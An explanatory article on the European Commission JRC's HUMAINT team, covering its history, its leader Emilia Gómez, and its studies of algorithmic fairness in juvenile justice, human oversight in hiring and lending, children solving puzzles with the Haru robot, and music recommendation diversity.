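# HUMAINT: the European Commission's research in Seville on how AI affects human behaviour

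## What is HUMAINT, and where does it sit in the European Commission?

HUMAINT, short for Human Behaviour and Machine Intelligence, is a research team at the Seville site of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. The team studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people. It has run experiments on how a computer's recommendation changes a person's decision and on how children solve puzzles alongside a robot. It also advises the Commission officials who write and apply the EU's rules on AI. Emilia Gómez, an engineer who came to the subject from music technology, has led HUMAINT since it began as a three-year project in late 2017.

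The Commission is the executive of the European Union. It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt. The Commission then enforces some of them itself and leaves the rest to national authorities. Its Joint Research Centre (JRC) supplies evidence but takes none of those decisions. Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026) repeat the JRC's formula for this work, "independent, evidence-based science for policy", in a recent JRC report. Independent here means free of companies and national governments. The scientists are Commission staff, as are many of the officials who read their work. The JRC has sites in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

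Much of HUMAINT's advice concerns the AI Act, the EU regulation of June 2024 that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Act bans some practices and lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A company must meet a set of requirements before it sells a system for a high-risk use. These requirements derive from voluntary guidelines by an expert group that the Commission appointed. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026), the group named seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Act turned part of the guidelines into law. Article 14, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning that a person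 can review and override what the system recommends. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes how such requirements are supposed to become checkable. European standards bodies write technical standards, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act, and market surveillance authorities enforce compliance.

### From a project to a permanent team

Universitat Pompeu Fabra, the Barcelona university where Gómez taught, announced the project in *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*. The notice is undated, but it advertises a public debate on 9 November and links to a newspaper article of 11 November 2017. The JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, created to prepare for new problems on the border of science and policy, hosted the project. The team barely existed then, and the university was pointing readers to an open call for postdoctoral researchers.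 A biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, gives 2018 as the year Gómez joined the JRC. The debate covered a good part of what became HUMAINT's programme. One speaker discussed ethical decisions by robots, another algorithmic bias, and a third the cultural bias of computer models of music.

The project proper began with a workshop in Barcelona on 5 and 6 March 2018. In *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, Universitat Pompeu Fabra listed three tasks for the participants: to draw up a research roadmap, to form a community of researchers around the project, and to find openings for joint work between the JRC and outsiders. The roadmap had to cover human and machine intelligence, the possible effects of algorithms on people's thinking and decisions, and the requirements for evaluation and regulation. Regulation was therefore on the agenda three years before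 the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The participants included computational neuroscientists, specialists in human-computer interaction and in medical technology, and former members of the university who had moved to Telefónica, the bank BBVA's data company and the music service Pandora. The proceedings appeared that June as *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (2018). They contain a short position statement from each expert, the results of the discussions, and a closing list of research topics and strategies, but no experiments by the team.

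In December 2018 the Commission and the member states published a Coordinated Plan on AI, and the JRC launched AI Watch to monitor the technology and the plan's progress, according to the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (2020). Most of AI Watch's work differed from HUMAINT's, as JRC staff counted investments, compared national strategies and tracked the use of AI in public administration. But Gómez was the service's scientific coordinator, according to *Emilia Gómez*, a profile by the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante. AI Watch also credited HUMAINT as its partner in research on trustworthy AI, which covered testing for bias by gender and age, making systems transparent, and working out how people should oversee them. AI Watch gave HUMAINT, a small academic project, a regular channel to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology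 (DG CONNECT), the Commission department responsible for digital policy, which developed the service with the JRC. AI Watch ran until 2022. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* names the Scientific AI Hub, a website for all the JRC's research on AI, as its successor.

The team moved closer to enforcement when the JRC inaugurated the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville on 18 April 2023, as the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023) announced. ECAT exists because of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks from the algorithms that rank posts or pick the next video. The Commission supervises those duties itself, so it needs people who can test algorithms. ECAT's *About ECAT* describes two missions: technical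 help with enforcement, such as inspecting algorithms and advising on access to platform data, and research on the long-term effects of these systems on society.

HUMAINT's three years should have ended around the turn of 2021. The OECD's *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez*, a biography from that year, still placed it in the Centre for Advanced Studies. By 2024, Gómez's own website described it as part of ECAT. The Joint Research Centre's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, a project page from March 2026, calls it a team "now well-established at the JRC". The Joint Research Centre's *FGIV* (2026), a job notice from the same spring, places it formally in the JRC's Algorithmic Transparency Unit. Some of HUMAINT's researchers therefore work alongside colleagues who help the Commission investigate platforms, and the two groups work on closely related questions.

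### Emilia Gómez

Gómez trained as a telecommunication engineer in Seville, studied acoustics and signal processing for music at IRCAM in Paris, and completed a doctorate at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in 2006. Her thesis was on the tonal description of music audio, which involves identifying features of a recording that a musician would notice, such as its key. This is part of music information retrieval, a field whose researchers build software that finds, sorts and describes music. Gómez says her aim in the field is to understand how people describe music and then imitate those descriptions with AI. She was the first woman to preside over the field's international society, and she co-founded BMAT, a company that grew out of Pompeu Fabra's music technology group.

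This work was already close to HUMAINT's subject. A programmer who wants software to describe music as listeners do has to find out how listeners hear, so the work involved studying people from the start. Once machine learning software had begun to choose music for people, and even to sing, researchers could also ask how it affected listeners and singers. In 2018 Gómez gave a keynote lecture on deep learning for singing, with "Impact on Singers and Listeners" in its title. She went on from music to study how AI affects jobs, decisions, fundamental rights and children.

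She still led the team at the end of 2025, when the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced her under that title for a conference in Seville. In March 2026 she co-wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). Her co-authors included David Fernández Llorca, another JRC researcher, and staff of the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most general AI models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* carries a standard disclaimer that they write in a personal capacity and that their views may not be the Commission's, so it is not Commission policy even though Commission staff helped write it.

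### How the aims have changed

HUMAINT's purpose in 2017 was to understand how machine learning might affect human behaviour and the welfare of society. The 2018 kick-off announcement narrowed this to "cognitive capabilities and decision making". The Joint Research Centre now says the original focus also included socio-emotional capabilities, but these seem to have been added slightly later. The 2018 announcement doesn't mention them, but *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour* (Gómez, 2022), a set of slides from a 2020 winter school, does. By 2020 the team was also studying children and robots. The goal was still scientific in January 2021, when *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021) described it as advancing the understanding of how AI systems affect behaviour, including both the help AI gives people and its possible influence on their decisions.

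The project page of March 2026 instead opens with the team "supporting the EU priority to boost AI adoption and innovation" while giving priority to citizens' safety and fundamental rights. Scientific understanding comes later, as the first of four priorities, followed by the social and ethical impact of algorithms, methods for trustworthy AI, and scientific contributions to EU policy.

Policy support is not new to the project. Gómez's slides of 2020 already listed it among the project's principles, and the work on offer in 2026 looks much like the older work. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) seeks someone to evaluate recommender systems and generative AI, with attention to fairness, transparency, human oversight and the protection of minors, and includes nothing about promoting AI. Still, the project was first described as a question, and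 a team studying a question may find that some use of AI does more harm than good and stop there. A team whose stated purpose includes wider adoption has a reason to go on and ask how to make that use acceptable. The change of wording does not show that any result was distorted, but it gives readers grounds to check whether the studies could have come out against the technology, and whether the team published those that did.

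### What the team studies, and how

Gómez named five topics in 2020: decision making, child-robot interaction, the labour market, medicine and healthcare, and music. By 2026 the Joint Research Centre was instead listing types of system: recommender systems (which choose what to show each user), facial processing systems, conversational systems (chatbots and voice assistants), and automated driving.

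Gomez Gutierrez and colleagues say they combine behavioural studies with machine learning and statistics, publish their data, code and research protocols so that others can repeat the analysis, and work with outside institutions. The 2020 slides list eight external fellows, four universities in Spain and England, other Commission departments and the Honda Research Institute. A HUMAINT study often has as many authors from outside the JRC as from within, which makes credit hard to assign.

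The early research on jobs shows how the disciplines fit together. The project's economists and computer scientists wanted to know which kinds of work AI might affect, but they could not compare job descriptions directly with AI test results. They therefore linked both to a list of 14 cognitive abilities, including visual processing, planning, navigation and modelling other people's minds. Experts answered several rounds of questionnaires that helped connect tasks at work to these abilities. The researchers then related the same abilities to results from scientific papers and benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. They tentatively concluded that machine learning research had mostly dealt with perception, such as seeing and hearing. That conclusion describes AI in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models, and is now badly out of date, but the method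 has aged better because researchers can add new benchmarks.

The 2020 slides describe three steps for studying decisions. The researchers first gather data on decisions that people have made. They then build models for the same task and compare them with the people on accuracy and on how they treat different groups. Finally, they design ways for people and algorithms to work together, so that people neither follow the algorithm blindly nor ignore it when it is right.

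### Some terms

Bias, fairness and discrimination have separate meanings in this research, though they are often used as synonyms. Gómez defines bias as a systematic deviation from the truth, which is a property of a statistical model. Fairness is a value judgement, and computer scientists have at least 21 definitions of it. Discrimination is a legal concept that depends on membership of a group. Protected attributes are characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age.

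The team's first large study of decisions concerned young offenders and used SAVRY, a structured questionnaire that professionals use to judge a young person's risk of violence. SAVRY covers 24 risk factors and ends in an overall assessment. Researchers often compare such judgements with a model's using the AUC, which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

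A tool with a good AUC can still treat groups unequally, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 young offenders, and 40 reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the base rates. In each group, the tool flags three quarters of the reoffenders, and three quarters of the people it flags do reoffend. On these two measures, it treats the groups alike. But in the first group it flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 60 who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 15 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 5 of the 80 who do not reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, called the false positive rate, is about 17% in the first group and 6% in the second. As long as the base rates differ, better programming cannot make all three measures equal across the groups for a tool that correctly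 flags some reoffenders and wrongly flags some other people, so someone has to choose which measure counts as fair.

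## How does an algorithm's advice change human decisions, and is the result fair?

HUMAINT's researchers used records from Catalonia's juvenile justice system to study the conflict between measures of fairness in real cases. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) covers all 4,753 young people who finished a sentence there in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. Professionals had assessed 855 of them with SAVRY towards the end of the sentence. The researchers trained machine learning models to predict who would reoffend by the end of 2015, and compared the models with SAVRY on those 855 people. Three of the four authors worked at the JRC and the fourth, Carlos Castillo, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra.

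Adding up the 24 SAVRY risk factors gave an AUC of 0.64, and the professionals' final judgement gave 0.66. The best model reached 0.71 by combining the SAVRY answers with age, sex, nationality and criminal history. The comparison slightly favours the models, because SAVRY rates the risk of violence, while the models learned to predict a new arrest, the outcome the researchers used for scoring.

The models were also less fair. Among young people who did not reoffend, they wrongly labelled foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards, and men more often than women. The SAVRY total was much more even between Spaniards and foreigners, but both it and the professionals did worse for young people of Maghrebi (North African) origin than for Spaniards.

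### Where the gap comes from

The arithmetic of the earlier invented example, written as a formula, accounts for most of the gap. Suppose that a share p of a group reoffends, and that a tool flags a share TPR of those who do (the true positive rate). The tool then correctly flags p × TPR of the whole group. Suppose also that a share PPV of all the people it flags do reoffend (its precision). Each correct flag then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group that does not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

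FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the Catalan data, 46% of the foreigners and 32% of the Spaniards reoffended. If a tool had, for illustration, a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each group, its false positive rate for foreigners would be 0.46/0.54 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or about 34%. For Spaniards it would be 0.32/0.68 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or about 19%.

The first rate is 1.8 times the second, and this ratio does not depend on the choice of 0.6, because any PPV and TPR that the two groups share cancel out. Unequal base rates alone can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one Tolan and colleagues found. They do not fully explain that gap, because the real models had a higher TPR for foreigners, meaning they missed a smaller share of the foreigners who reoffended.

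The SAVRY total avoided most of the gap because it hardly differed between the groups. Foreigners averaged 16.3 points out of a possible 48, and Spaniards 15.3. But when one group reoffends less often, equal false positive rates can make a high-risk label less reliable for that group. If a tool flagged 60% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in both groups, then at the Catalan base rates 63% of the foreigners it flagged would go on to reoffend, but only 48% of the Spaniards.

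The base rates may be wrong because Tolan and colleagues counted arrests. If the police watch foreigners more closely, foreigners will have more arrests for the same behaviour. Adjusting the model cannot show how much of the difference comes from policing.

### Attempts to repair the models

Tolan and colleagues thought that deleting sex and nationality from the data would not be enough to fix the unfairness. Other information, such as a person's criminal record, can be correlated with nationality, so a model can pick up the same pattern without nationality data. In their results, the models that used only SAVRY answers had no information on nationality but still wrongly flagged Maghrebi youths too often.

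In 2020 the team returned to the same data to test two possible causes of the unfairness, differing base rates and information correlated with sex or nationality. They added cases to the training data until the groups reoffended at equal rates and, separately, transformed the data so that it no longer revealed a person's sex or nationality. Both changes narrowed the gaps, so both causes contributed to the unfairness. Equalising the base rates lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on average, and transforming the data lowered it by about 0.06.

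Neither change reliably fixed the unfairness. Part of the gap between Spaniards and foreigners narrowed only because the algorithm made more mistakes about Spaniards, which did not help foreigners. With only 108 young women in the data, some corrections overshot and left women worse off than men. Equalising the rates for foreigners as a whole still left Maghrebi youths at a disadvantage. The team did not recommend either method as a solution, and concluded that machine learning in criminal justice would still need human oversight.

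### People who predict with an algorithm's help

Human oversight can fail in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong, which leaves a biased system's advice uncorrected. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice even when following it would give better results, which may lead an overseer to replace a fair system's advice with a prejudice.

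*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use an algorithm's advice. Tolan was the only one of the five authors from the JRC. The 609 participants were 541 people from a crowdsourcing website and 68 students and professionals in data science, criminology and related fields, some of them staff of the Catalan justice department. Each participant estimated the risk of a new violent crime in 11 cases adapted from the records of adult prisoners. Most then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm was a machine learning version of RisCanvi, the risk tool that Catalan prisons use.

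Participants generally became more accurate after seeing the algorithm's estimate. The average AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.67 in one crowdsourced group, and from 0.64 to 0.71 among the students and professionals. However, the control group scored 0.65 without help, only slightly below the crowdsourced group's final score. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first estimate. Few of the differences between the helped groups and the control groups were statistically significant. Only three of the 11 cases involved people who had reoffended.

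Participants showed little sign of following the algorithm blindly. Those with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their estimates, while data scientists revised 13%. Most participants wanted an expert to make the final decision, and after the experiment many wanted less automation than before. But the study measured accuracy, so it could not show whether the advice made people's judgements fairer.

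### The hiring and lending experiment

A larger experiment measured discrimination directly. The EU Policy Lab, a JRC unit that works on foresight, design and behavioural research, led it with support from colleagues at ECAT, according to the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, including Vasiliki Charisi and other HUMAINT researchers, presented the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* at a conference in 2024. They gave a fuller account in a JRC report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

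The researchers wanted professionals to choose between real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, which stood in for job performance. Each also decided how much, if anything, to repay on a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300. On average they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

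The researchers used these results to train four models, a "fair" and a "generic" one for each of the two tasks. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They predicted whether an applicant would be in the top 30%, using age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For the fair models, the researchers first tried giving some training examples more weight than others, but they could not correct for both gender and nationality at once. They left both out instead, and accuracy fell from about 92% to 85%.

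The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, again in Italy and Germany, to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 were given the fair model and 477 were given the generic one. Everyone first stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs for the characteristics that had raised or lowered the grade. They also knew what sort of model they had. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on theirs would ensure they did not.

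The professionals' choices affected how much money they and the applicants received. A recruiter earned four points for every sum the chosen applicant had solved, minus the applicant's 100-point wage, and a banker earned whatever the chosen applicant had repaid. Every 100 points were worth €4.30. Applicants got their wage or loan only if a professional chose them.

### What the advice did

The professionals made little use of the models. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They also rated the two models as about equally fair, despite the warning.

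Their earnings show what they gave up. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the models recommended.

| Condition | Average loan repayment (points) | Average sums solved by the hired applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Fair AI, actual choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, if followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI, actual choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, if followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |

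Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. Access to a model did not improve their choices, although they would have done better by following it. The models' advantage may be overstated, because the applicants came from the 528 people whose results had trained the models, and the researchers kept no separate group for a final test. The incentive was also small, since a recruiter who always followed the generic model would have gained less than a euro.

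The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Those given the fair model showed no preference for women, and those given the generic model favoured men. The group with the fair model still favoured Germans, and the generic model's grades pushed choices towards them. These results are averages over both professions. Bankers without AI showed no bias by gender or nationality, so the starting bias came mainly from recruiters.

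The advice reversed the generic group's gender bias even though the professionals nearly ignored it. They made more than 5,700 choices, and the model always favoured the same gender, while their own preferences partly cancelled out (51% said they preferred men). Their original bias must also have been small for such weak influence to reverse it. The evidence on gender is less secure than the evidence on nationality. When Gaudeul and colleagues looked at the grades for individual characteristics, the nationality grade clearly influenced choices, but the gender grade had only a marginal effect.

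### How far the conclusions hold

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination by AI. Their results support this, since professionals who knew that the generic model used gender and nationality did not filter out its bias. But a generic model deciding alone would have picked the applicant it graded higher every time, so the professionals probably weakened its bias a good deal by ignoring most of its recommendations. They ignored the fair model just as much, so they did not provide the selective correction that lawmakers hope for from human oversight.

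The conference paper also concludes that professionals overrode the fair model to favour the applicants they personally preferred, but this conclusion fits the data less well. The researchers had tested a concern from earlier work that even an unbiased model could make a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might hire a woman only if she would do the job much better than a man. If she would do it only slightly better, a manager who has to guess may overrate her and hire her, while one with an accurate model will see that her lead is too small and hire the man.

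The experiment found no such effect. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices to the same extent with the fair model, the generic model and no AI. This is reassuring about that worry, but it also weakens the explanation that people overrode the fair model's advice. Their choices would show the same pattern whether they studied the advice and rejected it when it conflicted with their preferences, or barely considered it and chose as they always did. The second explanation is simpler and fits the 55% better.

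The paper calls this behaviour "algorithm aversion", which fits one common definition of the term, since the professionals rejected advice that would have earned them more. But the experiment can't show whether they distrusted algorithms in particular, because people often give too little weight to anyone's advice and no group received the same advice from a human colleague. The experiment is evidence against automation bias, at least for a model that shows grades and plus signs. A chatbot that argues for its recommendation could well be more persuasive.

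The fair model's makers only removed gender and nationality, a remedy that the Catalan study had described as insufficient four years earlier. Income, education and age can all differ between men and women or between Italians and Germans, so a model that gives gender no weight can still recommend one sex more often or make more mistakes about it. Telling professionals that relying on such a model "ensured" they would not discriminate was therefore too strong. The experiment shows how people respond to a model that does not use gender or nationality and is labelled fair, but not how they would respond to one with equal error rates for each group.

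The experiment also gave human judgement little chance to prove useful. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities. But during the experiment they never met an applicant, and they saw the same few characteristics as the generic model. Recruiters who had read a reference or talked to an applicant might have had better reasons to overrule the model.

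*Better together* (Corrêa et al., 2025) identifies three arguments in the literature for why human oversight makes AI fairer: people can correct bias and error, a person can answer for the decision, and people can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The article is a legal and conceptual analysis of the AI Act, so it does not test them. The hiring experiment is evidence against relying on the first argument. It provides no evidence about the second and little about the third, because the professionals had no individual circumstances to consider.

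In September 2025, the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions published guidance on what human overseers need. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), overseers should be able to overrule a system without fear of repercussions and should have the information they need to evaluate its decisions. The professionals in the experiment largely had both. They were free to ignore the model, could see how each characteristic had counted, and knew whether the model used gender and nationality. They still followed the two models equally often. They received no feedback on whether their choices, or the model's, had turned out well, and in the interviews they complained that they could not judge either without it.

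## How do robots, chatbots and recommendations affect thinking and wellbeing, especially in children?

Unlike the professionals in the hiring experiment, who already understood their task, a child who takes a machine's advice is often still learning. Help that produces the right answer can also leave the child with less practice. HUMAINT's researchers first studied this problem with a puzzle and a small robot.

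### Solving a puzzle with Haru

The puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player first has to move all the smaller ones off it, and then move them all again to put them back on top. Each added disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so d disks need at least 2^d − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 15 for four and 127 for seven. Psychologists use the puzzle to study planning, because the best move often seems to lead away from the goal and the child has to resist a more tempting one.

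In *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction* (2020), Charisi, Gomez and colleagues gave the puzzle to 20 children aged 6 to 11 at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school. Each child had four short sessions within a week, the first and last without a robot. In the second and third, the child worked with Haru, a tabletop robot from the Honda Research Institute in Japan. The institute also took part in the study. Haru suggested moves without speaking, by showing the colour of a disk and the number of a peg. A researcher hidden in a corner of the classroom watched through a camera and controlled the robot, a common method in robotics known as "Wizard of Oz". The team told the children beforehand that a person was operating the robot.

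Ten children took turns with Haru, which commented on each of their moves and then suggested the next one. The other ten worked alone and got a suggestion only when they asked aloud or pressed a button. To compare puzzles of different sizes, the researchers divided the number of moves a child made beyond the minimum by the minimum. The table gives the averages as percentages, with the number of attempts in brackets.

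| Disks | First session, alone | With Haru, taking turns | With Haru, on request | Last session, after taking turns | Last session, after help on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% (18) | 43% (1) | – | – | – |
| 4 | 103% (16) | 31% (6) | 45% (7) | – | 60% (1) |
| 5 | 117% (5) | 15% (13) | 66% (12) | 352% (2) | 100% (2) |
| 6 | – | 12% (14) | 118% (10) | 178% (4) | 255% (2) |
| 7 | – | – | – | 159% (5) | 115% (4) |

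While Haru was there, the children who took turns with it came close to perfect play, as expected, since the robot supplied so many of the moves. In the last session, after it had gone, they did worse than the children who had asked for help. Averaged over all attempts, they made about 200% more moves than necessary, compared with about 140% more for the children who had asked for help. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 124 percentage points, so the true gap could be close to zero.

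Other features of the study make the result weaker than the p-value suggests. Six of the ten children in the on-request group never completed the first session, so nobody can check whether the groups started out equally good or compare how much they improved. Across both groups, the change from the first session to the last was not significant (p = 0.286). The children also chose when to add a disk, so the final comparison mixes easy puzzles with hard ones. With six disks, the on-request group did worse, though on only two attempts.

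Charisi and colleagues think that children who decide when to ask for help have more room to explore, and that exploring helps them learn. But the children who got help on request also received less of it and made more moves on their own, so the extra practice may explain the result even if being in control had no benefit. A third group that received as many hints as the on-request group, but at times the children didn't choose, would separate the two explanations.

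Nine of the ten children in the on-request group asked for help at least once, and the younger ones asked most. Children using four disks, whose average age was 6.8, made about one request for every four moves in the ideal solution. Those using six disks, whose average age was 8.3, made about one for every 33. Three children asked often and made few unnecessary moves, while six asked rarely and needed more than twice the minimum number of moves.

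### When the robot is unreliable

The team planned a larger follow-up study with a robot that needed no hidden operator. *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving* had tested children one at a time. *The effects of robot cognitive reliability and social positioning* (2021) reports an experiment in which an autonomous Haru worked with pairs of children, 84 in total, aged 5 to 8. The researchers varied how reliable the robot was at the task and how it positioned itself socially in the group. All the children first worked without the robot, then took turns with it, and finally had it available on request. Because everyone followed the same order, the experiment did not repeat the earlier comparison between taking turns and using the robot on request.

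Children with the reliable robot solved the problem better, but those with the unreliable robot interacted more with each other about the task. They may have stopped trusting Haru and begun to work things out together, which many teachers would welcome, though some of the extra interaction may have been shared confusion. Judging a learning aid only by how well children perform while using it would miss this difference. The researchers proposed a robot that adapts its behaviour to the support a pair needs. Sometimes holding back hints might have the same effect as making deliberate mistakes, without misleading the children.

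### What children asked Haru's designers to change

Honda wants Haru to become a companion for children at school and at home, which raises questions that cannot be studied with a puzzle. In 2020 the JRC and the Honda Research Institute began to pilot UNICEF's draft guidance on AI for children. UNICEF's *Honda Research Institute Japan & European Commission, Joint Research Centre*, a case study from October 2021, describes how the two organisations changed Haru.

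In early sessions, children said they would like to tell Haru personal stories, as long as it did not pass them on. The designers therefore added a privacy module intended to give children, parents and carers control over private information. The children also wanted to understand what Haru was doing and why. A second module now lets it explain its sensors and cameras in simple phrases and offer to switch the camera off. If the child accepts, the activity continues without Haru tracking the child's movements. Haru's perception software does not identify individuals, and Honda does not use what it records to improve the system. The institute replaced the physical robot with a tablet version for long, unsupervised use at home, because the prototype's safety around children was still a concern.

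The partners also asked 20 pupils at a high school in Tokyo and 24 at a primary school in eastern Uganda what fairness meant to them. Over four sessions, the pupils discussed everyday situations, local tales and *Pinocchio*, then imagined fair and unfair robots. The Ugandan children talked more about physical safety and scarcity, such as having to sleep outside when a house is overcrowded. The Japanese children talked more about psychological harm, such as adults scolding a child without asking why the child misbehaved. UNICEF attributes the contrast to culture and economic circumstances. Age may also have contributed, since one group was in high school and the other in primary school.

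The camera switch and the tablet version are real changes, and the camera switch came directly from what children said. There is much less evidence on whether they work. According to the case study, pupils in Tokyo got better at the Tower of Hanoi and understood Haru better, and attendance rose at the Ugandan school, especially among girls, but it gives no figures for either claim. The case study was written with support from Randy Gomez of Honda and Vicky Charisi of the JRC, whose project it describes, so it is not an independent evaluation.

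### Children's rights and three kinds of system

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on social robots, recommender systems and conversational agents. Its seven authors, including Gómez and Marina Escobar-Planas, came from three JRC units. After the review, they held workshops with young people, scientists and officials.

Their review of conversational agents shows why a system built for adults can fail a child at several points. In the traditional design, one module turns speech into text, and it may make mistakes with children because their voices are higher and have a different rhythm. The next module interprets the text, and may have trouble with grammatical mistakes and invented words. A third selects an action, which must take account of the child's legal position. For example, an assistant that lets an adult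 buy something should not let a six-year-old do so. A fourth composes the reply, which may need simpler words. A trustworthy agent for children therefore needs changes throughout the system.

Poor accuracy can also be unfair, since accuracy varies with a child's age, language and social background. An agent that works well carries a different risk, because children tend to treat a talking robot or smart speaker as a friend, and may trust it too much and tell it private things. Researchers have tried to reduce this risk by making the machine explain what it is.

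Recommender systems can help children find books, videos and learning material. They also tend to offer content similar to what a child has already watched, and many are designed to keep the user engaged, which may encourage dependence. Charisi and colleagues found some promising results for robots in language learning, problem solving and the social skills of autistic children. Most of the experiments were short, took place in controlled settings and may have measured the excitement of meeting a robot for the first time. Both Haru experiments also used controlled tasks, although in the first the team let the children play with the robot beforehand to reduce the novelty.

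### The workshops

The youth panel had only 18 participants, from nine countries, and a few were already adults. Ten of them, aged 14 to 20 and from eight countries, met JRC experts online for two days in April 2021. These ten were youth ambassadors for online safety, so they probably knew more about the subject than most people their age. The other eight were Spanish teenagers who sent in the results of two workshops of their own. No young children took part, although children as young as five had worked with Haru.

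The participants worried about how much personal data they gave up in return for free services, and one doubted that a teenager who wanted to keep in touch with friends could really refuse. They asked for notices when a service was using AI, similar to cookie notices, and for explanations in language children could follow. They also wanted designers to assess the risks to children before releasing a product.

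Later that year, eight JRC researchers, eight outside experts and seven EU policymakers met in three further workshops and agreed on five requirements. AI for children should be transparent and accountable, include all children without discrimination, keep them and their data safe, and respect their agency, including their freedom not to use AI at all. The fifth and most unusual requirement, "AI minimisation", would restrict AI to tasks with a valuable purpose, much like the rule that companies should collect no more data than they need. This was a notable position for a team whose website would later open with support for AI adoption. The group did not settle which purposes count as valuable for children.

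The experts named three main gaps in knowledge: how AI affects children's thinking, development and play; what schools should teach about AI; and how to check users' ages better. They wanted better age checks because children of the same age differ widely in ability and a strict check may require more personal data. Their questions about the first gap were very basic, such as "What does AI do to children's brains?" They called for studies that follow children over long periods, because a child's abilities change quickly even without AI.

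### Twelve weeks of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo ran a longer study, though with adults, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022). They followed 110 people aged 18 to 42 from Italy, Spain and Portugal for 12 weeks. The participants did not often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks they listened to music as usual. In the next four they heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday, 20 mixes in all, and in the last four the recommendations stopped. Half the participants heard a different genre of electronic music each day, while the other half heard only trance, a fast and energetic style.

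After each mix, participants could open a playlist with the full tracks. They got no extra pay for this, so opening it was a fair sign of curiosity. A median of 15 people in the varied group opened the playlist after a session, compared with 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group seemed to like the music slightly less. A recommender optimised only for ratings might have chosen the trance.

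This is the study's strongest result, but its statistical support is weaker than it looks. Porcaro and colleagues formed the hypothesis after seeing the pattern in the data, then tested it on the same data. Their test also treated the 20 sessions as independent, although the same people took part throughout. Because trance was the only alternative, the study cannot distinguish the effect of variety from that of hearing trance 20 times.

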